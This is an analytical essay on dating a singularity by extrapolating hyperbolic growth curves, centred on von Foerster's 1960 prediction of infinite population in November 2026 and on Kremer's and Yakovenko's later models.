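# Can the Singularity be dated to a particular century from population and historical trends?

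## What it means to date a singularity

The technological singularity is a proposed period in which technical progress, usually through artificial intelligence, becomes so fast that life before it is no guide to life after it. People have tried to estimate when it might come from the state of AI research and from historical trends. Since 1960, some physicists, engineers and economists have fitted curves to long historical series, such as world population since the year 1 or world output since 10,000 BCE, and extended the curves into the future. Some of these curves reach infinity at a definite date. Most of the dates lie in the twenty-first century, and the first famous one, from a 1960 population curve, is 13 November 2026.

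### Two meanings of the word

The technological meaning of "singularity" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge brought the term into wide use in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

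The word "singularity" has a narrower meaning in mathematics. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives the usual definition, that a function has a singularity at a finite time t* if its value grows without limit as t approaches t*. For example, 1/(10 − t) equals 1 when t is 9, 10 when t is 9.9 and 100 when t is 9.99, and it has no value at t = 10. This kind of finite-time singularity is a property of an equation, and nobody expects the actual number of people to become infinite.

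Forecasters connect the two meanings by inferring that if an equation has described history well and then breaks down at a certain date, something in the world probably has to change by about that date. Two geophysicists, Johansen and Sornette (2001), make this inference most clearly in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They write that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and compare them to phase transitions in physics. The comparison has some force, because physicists do locate real transitions this way. But physicists also have a theory of the material and can repeat the experiment, while human history has happened only once.

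Even if the inference holds, it gives at most a date, and the claim that AI is what happens on that date needs separate support. Johansen and Sornette expect a new regime of some kind around 2052. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, takes a singularity in 2030 as the date when world population will peak and start to fall, with no machine intelligence involved. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, interprets the infinity in his model of world output as a sign of instability, which could mean an economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, or a collapse.

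There is also a technical reason not to take the infinity literally. Bellina and colleagues point out that a model that moves in steps of a year or a generation never reaches infinity at a finite date, however fast it grows. Only the continuous version does, because it allows infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Roodman makes the same point about real inventions, which take time to spread, though growth could still become enormous.

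### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Dating a singularity depends on how the growth rate behaves. The growth rate here is the percentage change per year, so going from 1 to 2 in a year counts as the same growth as going from 2 to 4.

In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant. A quantity that grows at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. It eventually passes any given level but never becomes infinite. In superexponential growth, the rate itself rises, so the doublings come faster and faster. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the rate rises as a power of size. Its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. Roodman recalls that the economist Robert Solow distinguished a quantity that eventually exceeds any bound from one that exceeds "any stated bound before Christmas".

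The table follows two quantities that both start out growing at 2% a year. The first keeps that rate. The second has a growth rate proportional to its size, so the rate doubles whenever the size does.

| Doubling | Exponential: time taken | Exponential: complete after | Hyperbolic: time taken | Hyperbolic: complete after | Hyperbolic: growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34.7 years | 34.7 years | 25 years | 25 years | 4% |
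| 2nd | 34.7 years | 69.3 years | 12.5 years | 37.5 years | 8% |
| 3rd | 34.7 years | 104.0 years | 6.3 years | 43.8 years | 16% |
| 4th | 34.7 years | 138.6 years | 3.1 years | 46.9 years | 32% |
| 5th | 34.7 years | 173.3 years | 1.6 years | 48.4 years | 64% |
| 10th | 34.7 years | 346.6 years | 18 days | 49.95 years | 2,048% |

Each hyperbolic doubling takes half of the remaining time, so all the doublings together can never take more than 50 years. World population grew somewhat like this for a long time. According to estimates that Johansen and Sornette collected, it took more than 1,600 years to grow from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years from one billion to two (1804 to 1927), and 47 years from two billion to four (1927 to 1974).

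Extrapolating a hyperbola means assuming that growth will keep accelerating, which is easy to miss. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad stresses that the acceleration has to be sustained through many orders of magnitude, and that many quantities grow quickly for a time and then flatten out, as in his example of world population.

### From a growth rate to a date

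Write y for the size of whatever is growing, and suppose that

growth rate = s × y^B

where s is a constant. The power B is the growth exponent. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the table. If B is 0.5, size has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles.

The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the size, so the yearly increase is

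dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

To find out when y becomes infinite, we can track y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule, y^(−B) changes at the rate −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt. Substituting the expression for dy/dt cancels the powers of y and leaves the constant −B × s, so y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year.

When the tank runs dry is then a matter of division. If the size today is y₀, the level today is y₀^(−B), and it reaches zero after y₀^(−B) / (B × s) years. Since today's growth rate is s × y₀^B, this is the same as

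years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The quantity y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. With B = 1 and growth of 2% a year, it reaches zero after 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years, the limit that the values in the table approach.

Johansen and Sornette note that any positive power, however small, produces a finite date. However, a small power produces a distant one. At the same 2% growth, the singularity is 100 years away if B = 0.5 and 500 years away if B = 0.1. Data that show only some acceleration are therefore little help in deciding whether it falls in this century, because we also need to estimate the size of B from the data.

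The formula also dates milestones before the singularity, which may matter even to someone who thinks infinite output is absurd. One is the start of explosive growth, when world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. This would begin 3.3 years before the singularity if B is 1, and 6.7 years before it if B is 0.5.

The formula should use the growth rate on the fitted curve, because the rate in any single year can be very misleading. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman, and had halved by 2020. With B = 1, the peak rate would have put the singularity in about 2016, and the 2020 rate puts it in about 2115. If growth stayed at 2%, the formula would always put the singularity 50 years away. Fitting a curve to the whole series avoids these shifts in the date, but it doesn't help if growth no longer follows the curve.

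### The straight line in 1/N

When B is 1, the quantity that falls steadily is 1 divided by the size. For a population N, a graph of 1/N against time is therefore a straight line sloping down, and the singularity is the date at which the line reaches zero. Exponential growth gives a straight line when the logarithm of N is plotted against time. These plots make the two kinds of growth easy to tell apart, whereas on an ordinary graph both look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

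Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, plots 1/N back to 10,000 BC and concludes that the supposed take-off of population at the Industrial Revolution is an illusion, since the line does not bend downward there. Yakovenko, who drew the same kind of graph ten years later and said he knew of no earlier one in the demographic literature, instead finds a switch to much faster growth around 1700.

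Nielsen does not use his lines to forecast anything, but his coefficients are enough to work out where each one meets zero. The line for AD 500 to 1200 reaches zero in 2013, the line for AD 1400 to 1950 in 2037, and a single line through the whole period since AD 500 in 2078. His line for 10,000 to 500 BC reaches zero at about 103 BC. On that fit, the population was growing by 0.252% a year in 500 BC, which by the formula left about 400 years. Instead, growth slowed to 0.066% a year by AD 500, and the population then followed a new and much shallower line. Nielsen warns that the BC figures are less accurate than the later ones, so this does not prove that a predicted singularity failed to occur. But it does show that a line that fit well for nine thousand years would not have been a safe guide to the next four hundred.

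The graph magnifies the distant past, where N is small and 1/N is large, and compresses recent centuries against the axis, so the least reliable data take up the most space. A slowdown appears as an *upward* bend away from the line, and Yakovenko's points bend upward after 2000.

### Putting the exponents on one scale

Many papers write the curve in another form. They count the years left until the singularity, call that number τ, and make the population proportional to 1 over some power of it:

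N = K / τ^k

*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), the source of the 2026 date, uses this notation and shows that the growth rate on such a curve is k/τ. Rearranging the formula for the years left gives a growth rate of 1/(B × τ). Therefore k = 1/B, so a large k means a small B and a weaker tendency to accelerate.

| Fit | Series | Exponent of τ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 1 to 1958 | 0.990 | 1.01 |
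| Johansen and Sornette, date left free | Population, year 0 to 1998 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 1 | 1 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000 to 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| Bellina and colleagues | World GDP, 700 to 2018 | 2 | 0.5 |

The second row, Johansen and Sornette's free fit, puts the singularity in 2078, decades after the others. It stands out because the date and the exponent trade off against each other, so a later date goes with a larger k. When they instead fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the exponent was 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14 respectively, according to Yakovenko's summary. The data do not sharply distinguish between these pairs. Johansen and Sornette also report that many different solutions from direct fits match the figures almost equally well.

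Some published exponents cannot be compared on this scale. Johansen and Sornette fitted the *logarithm* of world output and of stock indices, so their exponents for those series describe a different curve that rises far more steeply. In lists of historical turning points, such as the one Bellina and colleagues use, the hyperbola describes how often turning points occur, and the total number of them grows much more slowly.

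The forecasts use data series on population, economic output, historical turning points, and computing power. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models a record of economic output that starts in 10,000 BCE or earlier. The turning points range from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy. Vinge based his date mainly on the steady rise in computing power.

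### A year or a century

A forecast of a year gives a date and a margin. Roodman's model has a median of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Vinge gave a window, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Someone who forecasts a century claims only that the event will come before the century ends, and that claim means little without a probability. Good made such a forecast in 1965, when he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Roodman's work supports both kinds of forecast, since his best-fitting model makes an explosion by 2100 almost certain. That result assumes the model has the right form, and his ranges leave out any doubt about this.

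From 2026, about 74 years remain until the end of 2100, so a curve in this literature reaches its singularity this century if B multiplied by the curve's current growth rate is more than about 1.35%. That requires growth of about 1.35% a year if B = 1, or 2.7% if B = 0.5.

The century of a singularity is much easier to predict than the year. Nielsen's three lines for the years since AD 500 give dates spanning 65 years, too wide a range to pick a year, but all three dates fall between 2001 and 2100. A forecaster can get the exponent somewhat wrong, or use poor figures for the Middle Ages, and still name the right century if growth stays on the curve. Predicting a century instead of a year doesn't help if growth leaves the curve, as population growth has since 2000.

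## Von Foerster's 1960 forecast: infinite population in November 2026

The 2026 date comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in the journal *Science* in November 1960. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist whose main field was cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

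### The coalition argument

Von Foerster and colleagues start with births and deaths. If each person has γ children a year on average, and a fraction θ of people die each year, a population of N grows by (γ − θ) × N a year. They call the growth rate, γ − θ, the "productivity" and write it as a.

Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The simplest version is a = a₀ − a₁N, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. Growth stops when a reaches zero, at a population of a₀/a₁. This curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

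Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. Fruit flies play something close to a zero-sum game against each other. People can form coalitions, and if the coalitions get large enough, the whole species acts like one player in a two-player game against nature. Adding people then makes the coalition stronger, which reduces the hazards they face and improves their living conditions, so a should *rise* with N. They tentatively made it a power of N:

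a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

This is the earlier growth equation with a₀ in place of s and 1/k in place of B. Its solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the time left until the date that von Foerster and his coauthors named "doomsday".

Any mechanism that makes the growth rate rise with population in this way produces the same curve, whether it is coalitions or the later economic argument that more people have more ideas. The paper's only direct support for coalitions is a general remark about social organisation, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. A good fit is therefore much stronger evidence for the equation than for the paper's explanation of it.

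### Twenty-four estimates and a date

To test the equation, they collected estimates of world population from encyclopaedias, almanacs, League of Nations and United Nations publications and older demographic studies. They threw out any that seemed to be copies of one another. That left 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958, though a note at the end adds that they left the year 1958 out of the calculations. They then used least squares, which picks the values that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible in total. It gave

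- doomsday = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The complete formula for the population in year t is therefore

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola with B = 1. In 1960, 67 years before the forecast date, the curve gave growth of 1.5% a year and a doubling time of 34 years.

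The forecast extrapolates far beyond the data if we count doublings. On von Foerster and colleagues' formula, the population doubled not quite five times between the year 1 and 1958, and then had to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years. They considered the extrapolation short because they measured it in calendar time, by which doomsday lay only 4% beyond their last observation.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person, a "hypothetical Adam", 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. They explained that the assumption that people communicate loses some of its meaning that far back, so they knew the formula had to fail at some point in the past.

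### The joke and the proposal

The forecast's exact day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko calls the choice a joke. The fit put the date 0.87 of the way through 2026, which is in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, too wide to determine the season or the day.

It is harder to say how much of the rest was a joke. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that the article's most famous line, that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", originally had them choke. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria and kept a straight face. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply. He had to revise the reply at the last minute when he learned that the letter was also a joke.

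The proposal at the end of the article seems to be serious. Von Foerster and his colleagues agree with the optimists of the time that technology would keep feeding people, and they expect this to hold for at least three more generations. But they think nothing external would then stop the growth, so people would have to stop it themselves. To hold the population constant, a must be zero, which means births must equal deaths. Nobody wants to shorten lives, so the birth rate has to fall. In 1960 that meant cutting it to about half, or an average of just over two children per family. They call the mechanism that would do this a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat.

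Von Foerster and his coauthors were vaguer about how population control would work. They mention legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and a proposal to send the surplus into space, with the drawback that nobody could be given a permit to return. Time reported that von Foerster, a father of three, considered such taxes comparatively painless. MacEachern notes that the paper leaves open whether population would be limited by birth control or coercion.

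According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), a chemical industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the forecast showed the need for pesticides, and in 1971 it came up in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

### The quarrel with the demographers

*Science* printed several critical letters in 1961, including *Population Density and Growth* by the demographer Ansley Coale, and von Foerster, Mora and Amiot answered them in two rounds. In *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026), MacEachern quotes critics who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Another demographer, Harold Dorn, wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events showed it to be unreliable.

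The Week, drawing on *Science*'s own look back in October 2026, reports the objection that the population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. This is correct, and it rules out an infinite population. But the formula's doubling time does not fall below nine months until May 2025, when the population would already be about 120 billion. Growth would reach the true biological limit sooner, since doubling in nine months would require every woman and girl alive to have twins. Even so, an alarming forecast could be consistent with the objection, and no one in 1960 could have used it to judge whether to expect 6 billion or 7 billion people in 2000.

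The more important disagreement was about method. Demographers forecast births, deaths and migration separately and then combine them, so they can account for a change in family size when they see one. Von Foerster and his colleagues combined everything into a single productivity term and assumed it would keep rising with population, as it always had. They thought the demographers were leaving out something essential, that people who cooperate enlarge the resources they live on. The demographers could answer that a long record of rising growth rates doesn't explain why couples would keep having large families.

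Von Foerster and his coauthors titled their 1962 reply *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers like to call their figures projections, meaning that the figures follow from stated assumptions. Readers who treat them as predictions are then responsible for doing so. The 1960 article could be defended in the same way, because its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it did over the last two millennia. But the text also says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is a forecast.

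The later contributions listed in Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* include James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?*, published in *Science* in 1975, and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, published there in 1987. In 1990 Umpleby described the dispute as a scientific revolution in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, with natural scientists challenging the demographers' established theory. The natural scientists had a decent case at that point, because the formula was doing well.

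### The formula against the count

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, 5.0 billion for 1990, 6.9 billion for 2000 and 27 billion for 2020. Counts from the time show when it went wrong. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977), drafted in September 1976, Keyfitz wrote that the population was just passing 4 billion. Moffett (1994) gave about 5.6 billion for the summer of 1994, and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) gave 5.8 billion for July 1997. The 2023 figure is from the World Bank, via Yakovenko. The UN estimate for 2024 appears in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The first and last rows use round numbers from *Scientist in 1960 Said the World Would End Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) in RedState, a partisan news site that doesn't give its source.

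| Date | Formula (billions) | Count (billions) | Count as a share of the formula | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | 107% | RedState |
| September 1976 | 3.7 | 4 | 108% | Keyfitz |
| Summer 1994 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 98% | Moffett |
| July 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 92% | Discover |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.06 | 15% | World Bank |
| Mid-2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 11% | UN, in IBTimes UK |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 | 0.4% | RedState |

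For more than thirty years the formula was off by less than 10%, and for most of that time it was too low. MacEachern writes that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still ahead in 1994, the halfway point between the article and doomsday. The two accounts differ little, since the formula and the actual population were nearly equal in those years. Dorn's joke about the record therefore proved wrong. MacEachern credits the formula with beating most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

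But the forecast and actual growth rates had diverged much earlier. In the table below, the actual rates for 1968 (the peak) and 2020 are Roodman's. Keyfitz remarked in 1976 that the population would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the then-current rate, which implies growth of 1.8% a year. Moffett wrote that the 1994 population would double by 2035, which implies 1.7%.

| Year | Growth rate the formula needs | Actual growth rate |
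|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1976 | 2.0% | about 1.8% |
| 1994 | 3.1% | about 1.7% |
| 2020 | 14% | about 1% |

Sometime between 1968 and 1976, the actual growth rate dropped below the rate the formula predicted, and it kept falling while the predicted rate rose. Population itself stayed above the formula's prediction for almost another twenty years, because fast growth in the 1960s had put it ahead. Serrin and Umpleby both wrote during or near this period. Anyone who checked the forecast against population size would have found population on or ahead of schedule, even though the acceleration the forecast depended on had already ended.

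For any forecast of this type, a long run of good agreement is weaker evidence about the final decades than it seems, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2027 is still rather flat in the 1980s. The growth rate gives an earlier warning than the total, but it is noisier. Sources disagree on when it peaked. IBTimes UK, relaying ABC News, puts the peak at about 2.3% in 1963, five years before Roodman's.

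The forecast fails even at the latest date within its stated 5.5-year margin of error, the middle of 2032. For a curve with the same exponent to reach infinity then, the population would have to be growing by about 18% a year at the end of 2026.

### The day itself

The anniversary got a lot of press, much of it good-humoured. *Science* re-examined its own article in October 2026, and Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Weltuntergang am 13. November?* (2026) described a social scientist who had remembered the date and planned a conference on the end of the world for that day. Ars Technica and Popular Science covered the failed forecast, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s and that the model matched reality only until then. UA.News wrongly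 describes the model as exponential.

Economist Javier Birchenall told ABC News that the article was a provocative warning about exceptional growth, according to IBTimes UK, and demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. That difficulty also affects demographers' forecasts, but demographers can revise their assumptions as families get smaller, while a formula with three fixed constants cannot account for the change.

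MacEachern notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues called for almost exactly that cut, yet the population is still growing. One reason is that, in their own equation, growth stops only when the birth rate matches the death rate. The death rate falls as people live longer, so half of the 1960 birth rate was no longer low enough. UA.News lists rising life expectancy among the things that von Foerster failed to foresee, but he and his colleagues mentioned its steady increase and warned that it would make matching births to deaths harder. Another reason is that a population with many young people keeps growing for a while even after families become smaller, as Moffett described for poorer countries in 1994.

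Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect the birth rate to fall so far without a global "peoplo-stat" to control population. The fall is part of the demographic transition, in which death rates and then birth rates drop as societies grow richer. It broke the link between more people and faster growth that their equation assumes.

### Yakovenko's refit

Yakovenko re-examined the hyperbola using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, during which the population rose from 4.5 million to 8.06 billion. He found that one curve doesn't fit all the data and divided the period into four stages.

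Until about 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential and very slow. The population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so it doubled about every 1,900 years. The abstract of his article gives 2,080 years instead of 2,800, but his other constants are consistent only with 2,800. If growth had continued at that pace, there would be about 200 million people today.

From 3000 BCE to 1700, growth gradually accelerated. Yakovenko describes this with a logistic equation in which he has changed the minus sign to a plus:

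dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Dividing by N gives a growth rate of 1/T + N/C, the sum of a constant term and a term proportional to the population. Growth looks exponential while the population is small and the constant term dominates, then hyperbolic once the second term dominates. In his fit, the two terms were equal in 1191, when the population reached 390 million. This curve also has a singularity, but in 3130.

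Around 1693, population growth shifted from that curve to a much steeper one. The equation is the same, but C is about a quarter as large, so the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled and the projected singularity moved from 3130 to 2030. This casts doubt on von Foerster and colleagues' claim that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. On Yakovenko's numbers, somebody who fitted the best available curve in 1690 would have been about 1,100 years out, with no sign of the error in the earlier data.

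Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for every extra billion people. He suggests that fuel supported more people, who in turn extracted more fuel. That is plausible, but two series that both rise sharply after 1700 would correlate fairly well under many other explanations.

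The fourth stage begins around 2000, when the population drops below the hyperbola. To describe it, he borrows a technique from quantum physics called avoided crossing. On the hyperbola, the population is C divided by the years left. He replaces the years left with

√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are the years left until 2030 and 32 years. Far from 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve looks like the old hyperbola. In 2030, the expression equals 32 instead of zero, and the population peaks at 8.23 billion. The curve then falls symmetrically, returning in 2062 to its 1998 level of 5.82 billion.

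The curve follows the population closely from 1700 to 2023, but its forecast comes mostly from the shape Yakovenko chose. The curve is symmetrical around 2030, so the decline has to mirror the rise, and it uses no data on births or deaths. Yakovenko acknowledges other ways to remove the infinity. In 1996 the physicist Sergey Kapitza removed it from the yearly increase instead of from the total, and got a population that levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase would then have to peak at the date of the singularity, and it had already peaked around 2000.

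His own curve has a similar problem with the growth rate, which peaks in 1998 at about 1.6% on the curve, but actually peaked in the 1960s at more than 2%. This weakens his explanation for the slowdown. He argues that the time a population needs to grow by a factor of e cannot shrink much below a human lifetime, and his fit gives a minimum of 64 years. At the 1968 growth rate of 2.1%, growing by that factor would take 48 years.

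He also predicts that annual carbon dioxide emissions will peak in 2030, but he took 2030 from the population fit and put it into the carbon dioxide formula, so this prediction is not independent support for the date.

### A ceiling of 8.23 billion

We can test Yakovenko's forecast soon. In the World Bank series he uses, world population in the middle of 2023 was 8.062 billion, 168 million below his ceiling of 8.23 billion. Population grew by about 1% in 2020, or roughly 80 million people. At that pace it would pass the ceiling in the middle of 2025. Even at half that pace it would do so in 2027, three years before the predicted peak.

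RedState's figure of about 8.3 billion for October 2026 suggests that the population has already passed the ceiling. Rounding alone can't account for this, since any number that rounds to 8.3 is at least 8.25. But the site gives no source, and Yakovenko notes that the World Bank's recent totals are slightly lower than the UN's, so the population in his own series may still be just below the ceiling. Only a very abrupt fall in births or rise in deaths would keep it below the ceiling until 2030.

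The United Nations' latest projection has the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026). That peak is two billion higher than Yakovenko's and 54 years later. It is also close to what demographers expected a generation ago. Wolfgang Lutz, whose work Discover described in 1997, thought that the population might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years and would probably never double again.

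Yakovenko replies that the UN keeps lowering its projected peak and moving it earlier. The UN's 2022 report projected that the population would stay at its maximum until 2100, but in 2024 its first key message was that the population would peak in the 2080s. He also finds his date roughly compatible with the UN's low scenario. On his research page, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, he listed talks on the subject up to August 2026.

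He is probably right about the direction of the revisions, but they would have to go much further to reach 2030. He allows that the decline might come a decade or two late and calls such a delay minuscule on the scale of human history, but twenty years is nearly four times the margin that von Foerster and colleagues gave in 1960. To get from its 2024 level to the UN's peak, the population would have to grow by an average of just under 0.4% a year for sixty years. A gradual slowdown from the 1% of 2020 could produce that average without a sudden turn at the end of this decade.

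## Kremer's 1993 model: more people, more ideas, faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues had an equation that fit the data, but little more than a guess about why it did. The economist Michael Kremer offered a better explanation 33 years later. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) derived the same hyperbola from two older assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that the available technology limits the size of the population. The second, from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, is that more people means more potential inventors. Ronald Lee had built a similar model in 1988, and Kremer added tests on a million years of population estimates.

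The link from population to invention depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from another's. A better plough takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand farmers use it or a billion. Population growth reduces the land available per person, but not the number of inventions each person can use.

### The loop in equations

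Kremer starts with output Y, which depends on technology A, population p and land T:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Because α is less than 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles the output. Land is fixed, so we can set T to 1. Income per person is then

y = A / p^(1−α)

The exponent 1 − α is land's share of output. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half of the crop and people in even very poor economies do some work outside farming.

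The model also makes the Malthusian assumption that population grows when income is above a certain level, shrinks when income is below it, and otherwise holds steady. This "subsistence" income need not be close to starvation, and it can differ between societies with different incentives to have children. In the simple version of the model, population adjusts immediately, so income is always at subsistence and p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share is one third, p is proportional to the cube of A, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

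Finally, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. With g for inventiveness per person,

growth rate of A = g × p

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of p = g/(1−α) × p

This is the growth equation with B = 1.

Suppose a country has 1 million people, each with a subsistence income of 1, and their inventions raise the technology level A by 10% over some period. Income rises to 1.1, more children survive, and population grows until income is back at 1. Population is then 1.1³ = 1.331 million, an increase of 33%. In the next period of the same length there are 33% more potential inventors, so A rises by 13.3% instead of 10%, and population grows by 45%, to 1.94 million. Growth has sped up because there are more people, although they are no richer or cleverer than before. If technology had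 improved by 10% in both periods regardless of population, population would have grown by 33% in each, which is exponential growth.

The model's prediction applies to the world as a whole, or to places with no outside contact, because ideas cross borders. It does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented.

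### A million years of growth rates

Kremer divided the time from 1,000,000 BC to 1990 into 37 periods, taking most of the figures before 1900 from an atlas of population history. He then used regression to fit a straight line relating population growth over each period to population at its start. The line should slope upward from zero if the simple model is right, but would be flat if technology advanced independently of population.

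In Kremer's data, each extra billion people goes with another 0.524 percentage points of population growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through zero. Kremer does not convert the slope into a date, but the formula for the years left gives one. On his line, the 5.33 billion people of 1990 should have been growing by 2.8% a year, which puts the singularity 36 years later, in about 2026, the same as von Foerster's date. But actual growth in the 1980s was 1.8%.

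Kremer took more care over errors than earlier curve-fitters had. He points out that random mistakes in the population figures should work against his model, because an underestimate makes later growth look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. A worse danger is that the compilers filled gaps to suit a theory. But the atlas's compilers seem to have believed in bursts of growth after great inventions followed by plateaus, and if they filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, that would also favour the rival hypothesis. Kremer gave long periods more weight than short ones, since chance events average out over time, and the slope barely changed (0.504). Two other historians' series gave 0.522 and 0.497, and a third, with only five data points, gave 0.816.

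Some checks went less well. In most regressions, neighbouring errors are similar, which suggests that the line misses a systematic pattern. Kremer suspects a break around 200 BC, perhaps because people were still settling empty land before then. When he estimated the exponent B from the data instead of fixing it, he got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and whether he included the 1970s and 1980s. He advises treating these estimates with caution.

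He also argues that the acceleration began long before the Industrial Revolution, and gives average growth rates for three long periods. The next table compares them with the rates his regression line implies for each period's typical population (the geometric mean of the populations at its start and end).

| Period | Typical population | Growth on the regression line | Kremer's figure for actual growth |
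|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 10,000 BC | 2 million | 0.001% a year | below 0.00073% a year |
| 10,000 BC to year 1 | 26 million | 0.014% a year | 0.037% a year |
| Year 1 to 1600 | 304 million | 0.16% a year | 0.073% a year |

The growth rate increased, but not in proportion to population. It rose about fiftyfold when farming arrived, then only doubled while the typical population became almost twelve times as large. These deviations barely affect the regression, because an error of a few hundredths of a percentage point is tiny compared with modern growth of 2%. The good fit therefore comes mostly from recent centuries.

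Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who doubts that history points to a singularity, makes a related complaint in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argues that Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth has increased, which everyone knew. In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Roodman replied that this is too harsh, since Kremer also tested whether his errors behaved like random noise, and a badly wrong curve would usually fail that test. Roodman adds that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1. But in the same discussion, Garfinkel reports a regression on the data up to 1700 that puts B between about −0.2 and 0.5, so on those data, growth before industry could have been exponential.

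### Lands that lost contact

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from each other, rather than growth rates over time. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and should have produced more ideas.

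By 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked as the model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and the Aztec and Mayan calendars. Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and polished stone tools, while the Tasmanians had neither and no way to make fire. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the chance of the four larger regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

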